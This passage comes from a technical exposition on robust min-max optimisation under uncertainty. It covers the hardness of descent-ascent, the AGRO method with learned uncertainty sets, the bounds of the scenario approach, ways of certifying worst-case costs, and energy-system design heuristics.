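- Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem is still PPAD-hard when x and u each range over their own box.
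- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved that any algorithm that learns about f only by asking for costs and gradients needs exponentially many of them as the number of dimensions grows. This holds even if P = PPAD and the algorithm may compute for as long as it likes between queries.
- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, extended PPAD-hardness to quadratic costs in which each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) also proves hardness for quadratic costs, and leaves open whether a coarse approximation is easier.
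- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, took the smallest case, with one number for each player. A deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries, so reducing the error by a factor of 100 can take 10 times as many.

According to Bernasconi and Castiglioni, descent-ascent behaves differently from minimisation because it lacks a measure of progress. Each step of gradient descent lowers the objective, so the method can't cycle. In descent-ascent, one player's gain is the other's loss, and no single quantity has to improve with each step.

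Older proofs encoded a hard fixed-point problem in the cost and used the linking constraint to keep x close to u. Without that constraint, a cost that rewards one player for imitating the other also rewards the other for moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore built a cost in which every local solution solves one of two hard problems. The pair solves a puzzle about logic gates if x and u are far apart where they should be, and the fixed-point problem if they are close together.

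These theorems apply to box-shaped sets and costs that are non-convex in x and non-concave in u. Robust problems in this area often have costs that are convex in x, which makes a stationary pair easier to find. Lin and colleagues cite an alternating version of descent-ascent by Xu and others that converges in this case. But as Example 2 shows, a stationary pair may give little information about φ(x), and computing φ(x) for a single decision can still be NP-hard, as it is for the neural-network sets of Goerigk and Kurtz.

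### Random restarts

Gradient ascent can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. The usual remedy is to run it from several random points and keep the worst case found. If each start reaches the highest peak with probability p, N independent starts all miss it with probability (1−p)ᴺ.

| Share of starts that reach the true peak | 10 starts miss | 20 starts miss | 30 starts miss | 200 starts miss |
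|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.000001 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.00004 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

With p = 5%, the planner needs 59 starts to bring the risk below 5%, and with p = 1% she needs 299. But she doesn't know p, and agreement between the starts is only weak evidence about it. If 5% of starts led to a higher peak and the rest to the same lower one, twenty climbs would all end at the lower peak more than a third of the time.

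The share of starts that reach the highest peak can also shrink quickly with dimension. Suppose the cost is a sum of 20 terms, each of which depends on its own coordinate and has two peaks, and a random start is equally likely to lead to either. A climb then reaches the highest peak in all 20 coordinates about once in a million starts. This problem is easy to solve one coordinate at a time, but a planner who uses a general-purpose climb may not notice that.

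Restarts work well for a fixed decision in Example 2. At x = 1 with small steps, half of all starts lie in the right interval, so 20 starts almost never all miss it. Restarting the joint method doesn't help. About half of the runs end at x = −0.5 and the rest at x = 0.5, and every run returns −1.25. The planner can fix this by putting the scenarios found by different runs on one list, as in the cutting-set methods. The best decision against u = 1 and u = −1 together is x = 0, with the correct worst case of −1.

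### AGRO

AGRO, a method by Brenner and colleagues, combines restarts with such a list. It solves two-stage problems in which u has many coordinates, such as a day of electricity demand and weather across a region. Its uncertainty set is the curved one from the first section, U = {g(z) : ‖z‖ ≤ Γ}, where g is the decoder of a variational autoencoder and z is a short code of L numbers. The autoencoder's encoder compresses u into such a code, and the space of codes is called the latent space.

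Brenner and colleagues choose Γ by encoding held-out cases and applying the calibration method of Hong and colleagues to the lengths of the resulting codes. With 100 held-out cases, Γ is the second-largest length.

This calibration guarantees coverage of the codes but not of the real cases. Decoding a case's code returns only an approximation of the case, so the code can be inside the ball while the case lies outside U. The decoder also maps the L-dimensional ball to a set with at most L dimensions, like a curved sheet in a room, and real data with noise in every coordinate would almost never lie exactly on it. The inequality true cost ≤ φ(x) therefore doesn't follow from the guarantee, though AGRO may still work well if U passes close to the data.

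The outer loop is column-and-constraint generation. To find the next scenario for the current x, AGRO does the following.

1. Draw a random code z in the ball and decode it into u.
2. Solve the recourse problem for x and u exactly, as a linear programme.
3. Compute how the optimal recourse cost changes with u. If an extra unit of demand in one town adds 5 to the cost, the gradient in that coordinate is 5.
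4. Use the chain rule to convert this into a gradient in z, and take a step uphill.
5. If z has left the ball, shrink it back to length Γ.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the cost changes by less than 0.01% or the climb has taken 1,000 steps.

AGRO runs ten gradient climbs from different starts and adds the result with the highest cost to the list. If none of the ten exceeds the cost already implied by the list, AGRO tries more starts, up to 200 in one experiment and 30 in the other, and stops if none of them exceeds it either. With 30 starts, the search has a 21% chance of missing a peak that 5% of starts lead to.

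Brenner and colleagues formulate an exact search as a programme with a binary variable for each neuron and products of continuous variables, but they expect it to be too slow at the sizes they need. They state that gradient ascent "is not guaranteed to converge to a worst-case uncertainty realization", because the recourse cost is not concave in z. Where an exact method would compute an upper bound, AGRO therefore uses the cost of the worst scenario its search found. This cost is a lower bound on φ(x), not an upper bound.

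### The two experiments

In the first experiment, factories decide how much to produce before they know demand, then ship goods and pay a penalty for shortages. Demand comes from a mixture of three Gaussian clusters. Brenner and colleagues ran 50 trials for each problem size. They compared AGRO with exact column-and-constraint generation, which used a budget set and, for the smaller sizes, also an ellipsoid. They judged each decision by its first-stage cost plus the 95% quantile of its recourse cost on 1,000 new cases. AGRO's advantage grew with the number of destinations and reached 1.8% on average.

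The run times below are in seconds and exclude about 30 seconds of training for the autoencoder.

| Destinations | Exact, budget set | Exact, ellipsoid | AGRO, L = 1 | AGRO, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 12 | 85 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 371 | 14 | 110 |
| 9 | 250 | Over the limit | 16 | 115 |
| 12 | 1,199 | Over the limit | 27 | 113 |

The exact method is about 75 times faster than AGRO with L = 4 when there are three destinations, but about 10 times slower when there are twelve. The larger latent space gave more reliable savings except with three destinations, where it produced unrealistic demands and the factories made too much.

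In the second experiment, Brenner and colleagues plan power plants, batteries and transmission lines for New England. The model covers six regions over 24 hours, with 427 uncertain values for demand and solar and wind output. They trained on 6,200 historical cases, calibrated on 100 and tested on 1,000, and repeated this eight times. Costs in the table are in billions of dollars and combine investment with a year of operation.

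| Method | "Upper bound" | 95% cost on new cases | Solution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, budget set with a box | 15.3 | 11.3 | 8.1 hours |
| AGRO, L = 2 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 36 minutes |
| AGRO, L = 4 | 12.8 | 10.4 | 38 minutes |
| AGRO, L = 8 | 13.6 | 10.8 | 51 minutes |

The best version of AGRO, with L = 4, found a solution that cost 8% less than the exact method's and took under a tenth of the time, including about three minutes of training. The budget set includes days that don't occur in reality, and on some of the worst days the exact method found, wind or sunshine fell to zero for an hour and then recovered at once. On the worst days AGRO found with L = 4, wind and sunshine changed smoothly, as they do in real weather.

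These comparisons change the set and the solver together, so the savings don't measure how good the gradient search is. The savings come from leaving out implausible days that lie outside the convex hull of AGRO's set, not from the set's non-convexity. In both experiments, once x is fixed, the uncertain numbers affect only the right-hand side of the recourse constraints. The recourse cost is then convex in u, so by the hull theorem the convex hull would have the same worst cases as the set itself.

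### An "upper bound" below the real cost

With L = 2, the planner would have expected a cost of at most $11.2 billion in 95% of cases. On new cases the 95% quantile was $14.9 billion, a third higher than expected and 32% worse than the exact method's result. Its standard deviation across the eight trials was 3.5, compared with 0.3 for L = 4 and L = 8. The gap between the expected and actual costs could arise because the set leaves out costly days that do happen, or because the search misses costly days that are in the set.

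Brenner and colleagues attribute the problem to the uncertainty set. They generated days with each autoencoder and measured the share of real days that had a generated day close by. It was 57% for L = 2, 77% for L = 4 and 89% for L = 8. The first production experiment supports this explanation, since small latent spaces there also led to occasional underestimates. The search should also have been easiest for L = 2, because a peak is much easier to find in a disc than in an eight-dimensional ball.

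That evidence is good but indirect. The bounds for L = 4 and L = 8 were above the real 95% costs, but this doesn't show that the search found the worst cases, because those sets contain days so extreme that even a mediocre search can find one that costs more than the 95% quantile. For L = 2, the search could have been checked directly against a 100 × 100 grid of codes. The grid would require solving 10,000 recourse problems, the most that ten climbs of up to 1,000 steps can require. If the grid found nothing much worse than the climbs did, the problem would lie in the set rather than the search. Brenner and colleagues report no such check.

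The case also shows that judging a method by its average accuracy can be dangerous. Over all rounds and trials, the worst recourse cost found with L = 2 differed from the 95% quantile on new cases by 14% on average, compared with 114% for L = 4 and 1,088% for the exact method. Yet L = 2 led to the worst decisions, because it sometimes underestimated the real cost, and an investment plan that is too small for real demand is very expensive to run.

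### Perturbed generators and normalising flows

An adversary can also change the parameters of the generative model, which shifts all the simulated scenarios together. *Sampler-Robust Optimization under Generative Models* (Zhang and Li, 2026) limits these changes to a distance ρ from the fitted values and has the planner minimise the worst average cost. For small ρ, Zhang and Li replace the search for the worst parameters with a single gradient step. For larger ρ, they use descent-ascent and update the adversary much more slowly than the planner, because fast steps can make the method unstable when the cost is not concave in the parameters.

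The theorem of Lin and colleagues uses the opposite step sizes, with the adversary moving fast. When the planner moves fast, she nearly always has the best reply to the adversary's current choice, so the method behaves as if the adversary had moved first. That order favours the planner and, as in Example 2, can understate the worst case. Zhang and Li prove that if the perturbed models include the true one, the worst average cost, corrected for the finite number of simulations, is with high probability an upper bound on the true average cost. Their theorem applies to the exact maximum over the parameters, which neither of their algorithms is sure to find.

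Wedemeyer and colleagues keep AGRO's ball of codes but replace the autoencoder with a normalising flow and drop the gradient search. A flow is invertible and its codes have as many coordinates as u, so u lies in U exactly when its code lies in the ball. Setting the ball's radius from the lengths of held-out codes would therefore give valid coverage of u. They instead look for the plan that stays feasible over the largest ball, and use that ball's radius, the "conditional flexibility index", to measure how much uncertainty the plan can absorb. The flow also takes forecasts or the time of day as an input, so the set changes with the context.

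They object to AGRO's gradients because differentiating through the recourse problem requires it to be convex, which rules out recourse decisions such as switching a plant on or off. Instead they write the task as a semi-infinite programme (one with infinitely many constraints) and solve it by adaptive discretisation, which adds scenarios to a finite list as the cutting-set methods do. Gurobi searches for a global optimum of each subproblem, so a finished run can provide the certificate that gradient ascent can't, as long as its arithmetic is accurate enough.

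In a small example, neither learned nor context-dependent sets were always better than simple ones. In a test of scheduling power plants under uncertain injections into the grid, information about the time improved the schedules.

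## Solving on sampled scenarios

Gradient search can miss the worst u in U without the planner noticing. She can also look for a decision that holds with high probability instead of in the worst case. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) introduced this method, called the scenario approach. She draws N values of u independently from one probability distribution. The draws can be past observations or simulations. She then solves the scenario problem from the cutting-set methods with these draws as the list, which gives a decision x and its largest cost s on the list.

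A violation is a fresh u from the same distribution whose cost exceeds s. The theorems of the scenario approach all guarantee, with confidence at least 1−β, that the violation probability of the computed x and s is at most ε. Here ε bounds the probability that a fresh u is a violation, while β is the risk that the N draws were unrepresentative.

This holds for any shape of U, including a union, a ring or the output of a neural network, as long as the planner can draw from it. But she doesn't learn how bad the worst point is. Suppose that on one day in 1,000 both suppliers in Example 1 charge 100. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 draws include no such day. The buyer would then split her order about evenly and compute s ≈ 3.2, although her worst-case cost is 100. The guarantee would still be correct, because the cost exceeds s on only about one day in 1,000.

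### The convex bound

Here "convex" means that the allowed decisions form a convex set and the cost is convex in x for each u. The shape of U and how the cost depends on u don't matter. Examples 1 and 2 both meet these conditions.

Let d be the number of optimisation variables, including s. According to Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, the guarantee holds if

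N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

N grows slowly as β shrinks, because β appears only inside a logarithm. For ε = 5% and d = 10, lowering β from one in a million to one in a trillion raises N from 953 to 1,506.

The formula simplifies a sharper condition from Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*:

Σ C(N,i) εⁱ(1−ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, with i running from 0 to d−1,

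where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The number d matters because a convex problem has at most d support scenarios, meaning scenarios whose removal would change the solution. In Example 1 the variables are t and s, so at most two price pairs fix the buyer's order, however many she draws. The condition can't be improved in general, since it is exact for problems that always have d support scenarios.

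With N = 1,000, β = one in a million and d = 10 (so x has nine coordinates), the simple formula gives a violation probability of at most 4.8%, and the sharper condition gives at most 3.2%. If x has ten coordinates, d is 11 and the bounds are 5.0% and 3.4%.

The 2009 paper applies the simple formula to a controller with two adjustable gains that must suppress noise in a system with four uncertain coefficients. The coefficients are nonlinear functions of two random numbers, so U is a curved sheet in four dimensions, much like the sets that AGRO generates. The cost is convex in the gains, and d is 3. For ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula requires 5,206 scenarios. With the best gains, the largest output variance among these scenarios was 1.16, so at most 1% of the possible systems exceed that value.

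A planner who cares only about the violation probability averaged over many samples can claim a tighter bound. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound of d/(N+1) on this average for convex problems under mild conditions, which is 1% here. This bound needs only exchangeable data, while the high-confidence bounds need independent draws. Split conformal calibration is the special case with one variable, the threshold q, in which the planner also discards the highest scores.

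### Counting the scenarios that matter

In a non-convex problem, the number of variables does not limit how many scenarios may be needed to determine the solution. Suppose a planner wants the cheapest of several hundred building sites, and each scenario rules out exactly one site. If the scenarios have eliminated the 100 cheapest sites, she picks the next one. She would choose a cheaper site if any of those 100 had no scenario against it, so it takes 100 scenarios to determine her choice. Gallo and colleagues (2026) note in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* that the number can be as large as N, and that these scenarios need not be ones whose constraints the solution only just satisfies.

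Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, therefore count after solving. The planner looks for a small group of k scenarios that would have produced the same solution on their own. The bound then depends on k:

ε(k) = 1 − (β / (N·C(N,k)))^(1/(N−k)) for k < N, and ε(N) = 1.

The proof is short. Fix k of the scenarios and consider the solution that they alone produce. If its violation probability is above ε(k), the other N−k scenarios all agree with it with probability at most (1−ε(k))^(N−k), since they are independent of it. There are C(N,k) ways to choose the group. Adding up these risks over every group of every size gives

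Σ C(N,k)(1−ε(k))^(N−k), with k running from 0 to N−1.

The formula for ε(k) makes each of the N terms equal to β/N, so the total risk is β.

For N = 1,000, β = 10⁻⁶ and k = 10, the bound is 7.26%. The planner can't know k before solving, so she can't choose in advance an N that guarantees a given ε, as she can in the convex case.

To find a small group of scenarios that reproduces the solution, she can remove one scenario at a time and solve again, leaving the scenario out if the solution stays the same. This takes N more solves. Any group that reproduces the solution gives a valid bound, so the group doesn't have to be the smallest.

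Campi and colleagues test the method on a system that a controller must bring close to rest in eight steps. Each input is a whole number from −5 to 5, and the matrix that governs the system is uncertain. Under an older theory, at most 511 scenarios matter in this problem, which is too many for a useful guarantee. With 1,000 scenarios, the removal procedure left only three, so ε was 3.9%. Over 100 repetitions with new scenarios, k was always between 3 and 7, and the bound held every time.

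### The tighter bound of 2025

The sum in that proof treats every group as a separate risk, which is wasteful. Garatti and Campi proved a tighter bound in 2025, which Peng and colleagues restate. It is ε(k) = 1 − t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

(β/N) Σ C(m,k) t^(m−k) = C(N,k) t^(N−k), with m running from k to N−1.

For N = 1,000 and β = one in a million, the two formulas give:

| Scenarios that fix the solution | Bound of 2018 | Bound of 2025 |
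|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 31.7% | 16.1% |

With ten such scenarios, the non-convex bound is now close to the 3.2% of the convex case with d = 10.

The tighter bound requires the solution method to be consistent. This means that the solution must not depend on the order of the scenarios, must stay the same when the planner adds scenarios it already satisfies, and must change when she adds one it violates. A global optimum with a fixed rule for breaking ties meets these conditions, whether or not the problem is convex.

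### What the solver has to do

None of these bounds requires a worst-case solver. The inner problem covers only the N sampled scenarios, so an undetected peak in U cannot invalidate the result.

The convex bound assumes the global optimum of the scenario problem, which convex solvers can find. The 2018 bound allows any solver that returns the same answer whenever it is given the same list of scenarios, provided that the answer satisfies every scenario on the list. Random restarts are fine if the planner fixes the random seed. She must use the same solver when she removes scenarios, because k counts the scenarios that determine this solver's answer, not the true optimum.

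A local solver can break the consistency that the 2025 bound requires, because adding a scenario that the current solution already satisfies may still lead the solver to a different local minimum. A planner with a local solver should therefore use the 2018 bound. That bound limits the violation probability, but the decision's objective value may still be far from optimal.

A suboptimal decision can be safer than an optimal one. In a power-plant scheduling test in *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019), schedules with some variables fixed in advance cost more than the optimal schedules for the same scenarios but always had lower violation probabilities.

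### Min-max problems with random constraints

Peng and colleagues apply both non-convex bounds to problems where chance affects the two players' constraints but not the objective. Each scenario defines a set of allowed decisions for the planner and a set of allowed replies for the adversary. Both players must stay within their sets for all N scenarios, so each added scenario can shrink their options. A violation occurs when a fresh scenario forbids the computed x or u.

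Their first theorem covers costs that are non-convex in x and non-concave in u, provided that all the sets are convex. It applies the 2025 bound to an approximately stationary point. The proof uses a measure of how far a point is from being stationary. Extra scenarios can't increase this measure at a point that satisfies them, because a smaller feasible set leaves fewer directions to move in.

This shows that the old point is still approximately stationary after the planner adds scenarios that allow it. But consistency requires the method to return the same point, and the proof doesn't establish this. The smaller sets may create new stationary points, and a solver may move to one of them. The theorem therefore requires a solver that keeps the old point, although Peng and colleagues describe their bound as independent of the algorithm. The 2018 bound doesn't require this.

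When the sets are not convex, the distance from stationarity may increase as scenarios arrive, so Peng and colleagues turn to the global min-max point. Consistency fails there too, for another reason. Suppose decision A has a worst case of 3 and decision B a worst case of 5, so the planner chooses A. A new scenario allows A and the adversary's best reply to it, but forbids the reply that gave B its worst case of 5. If B's worst case drops to 2, the planner switches to B, even though the new scenario was compatible with her old solution. The 2025 bound therefore doesn't apply. Their second theorem uses the 2018 bound instead and assumes that a solver finds the global min-max point.

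In their numerical test, each player picks a number from [−2θ,−θ] ∪ [θ,2θ], where θ is uniform between 1 and 1.5. This set has the same shape as U in Example 2. The cost function is a fourth-degree polynomial in x minus the same polynomial in u, plus 10xu. They drew between 1 and 100 scenarios, repeated each case 200 times with β = 1%, and measured violations on 10,000 fresh scenarios, and the bound always held.

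The test was easy, however, because only the smallest and largest θ affect the players' options. So k is at most 2, and the bound for 100 scenarios is at most 16.5%. A new θ falls outside the range of the first 100 only about 2% of the time.

### From the samples back to the worst case

A planner who knows more about the distribution can turn a sampled guarantee into a certified upper bound. Suppose the cost of x changes at a rate of at most L as u moves, and every ball of radius r centred at a point of U has probability above ε. If some u* in U cost more than s + Lr, every u within r of u* would cost more than s, and the violation probability would be above ε. So if the violation probability is at most ε,

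φ(x) ≤ s + Lr.

In Example 1, suppose the prices are uniform over the two discs and the buyer draws 1,000 of them. With d = 2 and β = 10⁻⁶, the sharper convex condition gives ε = 1.7%. A ball of radius 0.27 centred on the edge of a disc has probability slightly above ε, and L is at most 1. The buyer's worst case is therefore at most s + 0.27, or about 3.5, compared with the true optimum of 3.21.

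The method fails in high dimensions. If u is uniform over a unit ball in 20 dimensions, a ball of radius r has probability at most r²⁰, so r would have to exceed 0.8.

Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2015), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, study this link between the optimal values of the sampled and robust problems. *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* gives an upper bound on how badly, rather than how often, a sampled solution can violate a constraint. Drawing more scenarios may not be enough when the set of decisions is not closed and bounded. For that case, Assif, Chatterjee and Banavar (2019), in *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case*, give a condition under which the sampled min-max value doesn't converge to the true one.

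### When a sampled guarantee is enough

If the planner builds U only for its coverage guarantee, she can get the same kind of guarantee about the true cost by sampling, without a set or a worst-case solver. Sampling suits problems where an occasional violation, such as a late delivery, is tolerable and where future cases resemble the sampled scenarios.

Solving on sampled scenarios can take far more data than calibrating an uncertainty set. For ε = 5% and β = one in a million, the simple convex formula requires more than 40,000 draws when there are d = 1,000 decision variables. Conformal calibration of a set at the 95% level can work with 19 cases regardless of d, although its guarantee then holds only on average over calibration samples. Simulated draws are easy to generate, but the guarantee then applies to the simulator's distribution. If the planner draws uniformly from U, ε limits the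 share of U's volume where the solution violates the constraints, not the probability of a violation.

Sampling is not enough if an opponent chooses u, since the opponent can choose values that violate the constraints. It is also not enough if a single violation means a collapse, unless the violation probability ε is extremely small. In the table that Campi and Garatti give for d = 10 and β = 10⁻⁵, limiting ε to 5% takes 581 draws and limiting it to 0.1% takes 29,513. The number grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, so a limit of one in a million would take about 30 million draws.

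## Stating the guarantee for a finished decision and judging reported results

A planner finishes with a decision x, an uncertainty set U and a number v that her software reports as the worst-case cost. Some errors made along the way weaken what she can promise about the true cost, and others only make the decision more expensive.

### How the errors combine

Suppose U has 95% coverage and v falls short of φ(x) by at most δ. Whenever the true u lies in U, the true cost is at most φ(x), which is at most v + δ. So the cost will be at most v + δ with probability 95%, but the planner has no such guarantee for v itself.

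This argument doesn't require x to be the best decision. If the outer solver stops at a decision whose worst case is ε above the lowest possible, the planner's guarantee still holds for that decision.

Both errors can occur together in Example 1. Suppose the buyer orders 60% from the first supplier, and her search for the worst prices covers only the second disc and finds a worst case of 2.92. The true worst case is 3.52, in the first disc, so δ is 0.60. An even split has a worst case of 3.21, so her choice of x adds 0.31 to the worst-case cost. She can promise that, with probability 95%, she will pay at most 3.52. If the prices are spread evenly over the two discs, she will pay more than 2.92 about one time in five.

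The planner needs a bound on δ at her final x, because the worst-case solver's average error can be smaller than its error there. The outer solver looks for decisions with a low reported worst case, so it tends to choose decisions where the worst-case search misses the most. In the false certificate described earlier, the worst-case solver searched only the first disc. Its error was zero for every order that gave at least half to the first supplier, but it rose to 3 for an order placed entirely with the second, which is the order the method chose.

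If a method bounds φ(x) only with some probability, the risk that the bound fails adds to the risk that the uncertainty set misses the true value. With 95% coverage and a bound that fails at most 1% of the time, the guarantee holds with probability at least 94%. Random restarts don't provide a limit on the probability that the bound fails.

| Error | Effect on the promise | Effect on the decision |
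|---|---|---|
| U covers 90% of cases instead of 95% | It holds with probability 90% | None |
| The reported worst case is too low by up to δ | It holds only for v + δ | The outer solver may pick a poor x |
| The reported worst case is too high | None, though the number is looser | The planner may reject a good x |
| The outer solver stops ε above the optimum | None | The worst case is ε higher than necessary |

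### Certifying a fixed decision

A planner who wants the full chain true cost ≤ φ(x) ≤ B can proceed as follows.

1. Fix x, U and the cost function. Any later change to x, even rounding an order to whole crates, means starting again.
2. Search for bad values of u with cheap tools, such as gradient ascent from many starts. Call the highest cost found A. If A is already unacceptable, go back and change the decision.
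3. Compute a certified upper bound B. Use the closed form or the dual if the problem has one. Otherwise use a global solver or a safe relaxation.
4. Report A and B together. The true worst case lies between them, so the gap B − A is the most by which A can understate it.
5. If a solver found the global optimum of a scenario problem, report that value too. It is a lower bound on the best worst-case cost, so B minus this value limits how much a better decision could save.
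6. Test x on fresh cases that played no part in training, in calibration or in the choice of x.

A global solver that runs out of time is still useful in step 3. Branch and bound keeps a valid upper bound throughout, so the planner gets a looser but correct B.

The simplest safe relaxation encloses U in a box. *Robust Network Enhancement* (2026) does this for a problem with uncertain utilities, keeping only the lowest and highest value of each utility in U. The resulting problem is deterministic, and its estimate of the worst case is conservative.

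In Example 2, take x = 0.5. A search finds a cost of −0.25 at u = 1. Filling the gap in U gives an upper bound of 0.31, so the planner would report a worst case between −0.25 and 0.31. If that range is too wide to be useful, she can tighten the relaxation by adding a multiplier of 0.75 for the constraint u² ≥ 1. This lowers the upper bound to −0.25, which equals the cost the search found.

### Calibrating the cost of the decision itself

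If the planner cannot obtain a useful B, she can calibrate the cost of her decision directly. She first fixes the whole procedure that turns a context w into a decision x(w) and a reported worst case v(w). The procedure's solver can be crude. She then runs the procedure on each of 99 held-out cases and computes the overrun, which is the true cost minus v(w). Let q be the 95th smallest overrun. By the same rank argument as for uncertainty sets, with probability 95% the overrun in a new case is at most q, so the true cost is at most v(w) + q.

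The guarantee requires neither convexity nor an exact solver, but the held-out cases must not have been used to build U or tune the procedure. If the decision depends on the context, she must also solve 99 robust problems. The guarantee applies only to this procedure, so she learns nothing about φ(x) or how any other decision would perform.

In *Beyond Prediction Residuals*, Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) calibrate regret in this way for linear programs with uncertain costs. They start with the decision that is best for a point forecast. If η is the calibrated quantile of that decision's regret, then with probability 95% the decision costs at most η more than the best choice in hindsight.

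They also prove that the same quantile cannot be used to find a better decision. Suppose a buyer forecasts a price of 2 at the first supplier and 3 at the second, so she orders from the first. If u₁ and u₂ are the actual prices, her regret is at most η whenever u₁ − u₂ ≤ η. The set of such prices includes a price of 2 at the first supplier and a million at the second, where moving even 1% of the order to the second supplier would cost her about 10,000 more. Because the set puts no upper limit on the second supplier's price, every alternative has infinite worst-case regret over it.

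To fix this, they calibrate SPO+, an upper bound on regret that also depends on the forecast. In the example, a threshold of η = 3 gives the set of prices where the first supplier is at most 1 more expensive than the second, and the second at most 5 more expensive than the first. The forecast decision now has a worst-case regret of 1. Giving the first supplier only five-sixths of the order reduces the worst-case regret to 0.83.

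The general bound on the regret of the forecast decision is max(η − 2Γ, 0), where Γ is the gap in forecast cost between the best and second-best corners of the set of allowed decisions. The calibrated set is usually a non-convex union of polyhedral pieces, one for each corner whose forecast cost is within η/2 of the best. The worst-case regret is therefore the largest of the worst-case regrets over the individual pieces. In tests on a knapsack problem, choosing the decision with the lowest worst-case regret cut the 95% quantile of realised regret by 9.1% and the average of the worst 5% by 13.1%, compared with the forecast decision.

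Upper bounds can also replace exact values during calibration. Bao and colleagues' method for calibrating sets of decisions must find the worst constraint violation over a set of decisions for every held-out case. When they can't solve that problem exactly, they use a computable upper bound, such as one from a Lagrangian dual. They prove that the guarantee still holds at every sample size as long as the resulting scores remain exchangeable. The calibrated set may be smaller than necessary. Their theorem doesn't cover local search, which can underestimate the worst violation.

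### Testing on fresh cases

A planner can check a promised cost without any theory of the solver by counting how often the true cost exceeds it in fresh cases. The precision of this check depends on the number of cases.

If the true coverage is 95%, the coverage measured on n cases has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/n). Even if a decision passes all n independent tests, the planner can rule out only failure rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because a decision that fails with probability r passes all n tests with probability (1−r)ⁿ, which is 5% when r is roughly 3/n.

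| Test cases | Standard error at 95% coverage | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 points | 26% |
| 100 | 2.2 points | 3.0% |
| 128 | 1.9 points | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 0.03% |

Patel and colleagues measured coverage on 1,000 cases in their knapsack tasks and on 128 in Manhattan. In Manhattan, the difference between 92% for one set and 94% for another is about one standard error, so it is weak evidence about which set covers more. In the knapsack tasks, some sets covered only 93%. The standard error from the test cases is 0.7 points, and the calibration sample of 1,000 cases adds an error of about the same size. Together they have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so a single result of 93% is not remarkable, though it would look like a failure if only the test error were counted.

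Test cases are no longer fresh once they have been used to choose a decision. Suppose a planner tries 20 decisions that each fail 5% of the time, and keeps whichever has no failure in 59 cases. Each one passes with a probability just under 5%. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. She can avoid this problem by picking the winner on one sample and testing it on another, or by using a method that accounts for the selection. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025) estimates both the miscoverage and the regret of any family of robust policies, with guarantees that hold for finite samples. The planner can then choose how cautious to be from the trade-off between the two.

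### A heuristic that on/off decisions can break

In energy planning, researchers proved a heuristic safe for one class of problems, showed how it fails outside that class, and measured the failure. The planner designs a local energy system by choosing the capacities of boilers, generators, heat pumps and storage. The uncertain u is a day of weather and demand, and the system's operator reacts to it.

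The feasibility time-step heuristic, which Teichgraeber and others introduced in 2020, starts with a few representative days and finds the cheapest design that can serve them. It then tests the design on every day in the historical record, adds one or more of the days it can't serve to the representative days, and repeats until the design can serve every past day. This is a cutting-set method whose worst-case solver searches only past days.

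Future days will differ from past ones, so the planner would also like the design to work for every weighted average of past days, that is, over their convex hull. If the operating problem is convex, as in linear two-stage problems, a design that works for every past day also works for these averages, because averaging the operating plans for two days gives a plan that serves the average day.

However, the average of "on" and "off" is not a possible plan. Wedemeyer, Cramer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Robust Energy System Design via Semi-infinite Programming* that a design can serve every past day and still fail on a day whose conditions lie between those of past days. Wedemeyer, Mitsos and Dahmen (2026) work out which features of real equipment cause this failure in *Robust Design of Multi-Energy Systems Accounting for Mixed-Integer Operational Problems*.

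Suppose a system has two heaters, each of which uses one unit of electricity per unit of heat. The small one can produce up to 10 units, and the large one must produce at least 12 whenever it is on. The electricity supply is 60 units. On one past day, customers used 50 units of electricity and 10 of heat, and the small heater supplied the heat. On another, they used 48 units of electricity and 12 of heat, and the large heater supplied the heat. Each day required exactly 60 units of electricity, including the heater's use. The average of the two days is 49 units of electricity and 11 of heat. The small heater can't produce 11, so the large one must run at 12, and the system needs 61 units of electricity. Wedemeyer and colleagues construct a similar example, with a gap between the largest output of one machine and the smallest output of the next.

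The answer also depends on whether the operator can throw away surplus energy.

| Feature of the operating problem | Surplus can be discarded | Supply must match demand exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Energy input is a convex piecewise-linear function of output | Safe | May fail |
| Energy input is a non-convex function of output | May fail | May fail |
| Machines have a minimum output when on | May fail | May fail |
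| A battery can't charge and discharge at the same time | Safe | May fail |
| An uncertain number multiplies an operating decision | May fail | May fail |

The rule for batteries is harmless in the first column because the operator can repair any plan that breaks it. Suppose a battery loses 10% when charging and 10% when discharging, and a plan has it charge 10 units and discharge 10 units in the same hour. The stored energy falls by 2.1 units and the battery delivers no net energy. The operator can instead discharge 1.9 units without charging, which leaves the same amount in storage, and discard those 1.9 units. If she isn't allowed to discard them, the repair fails.

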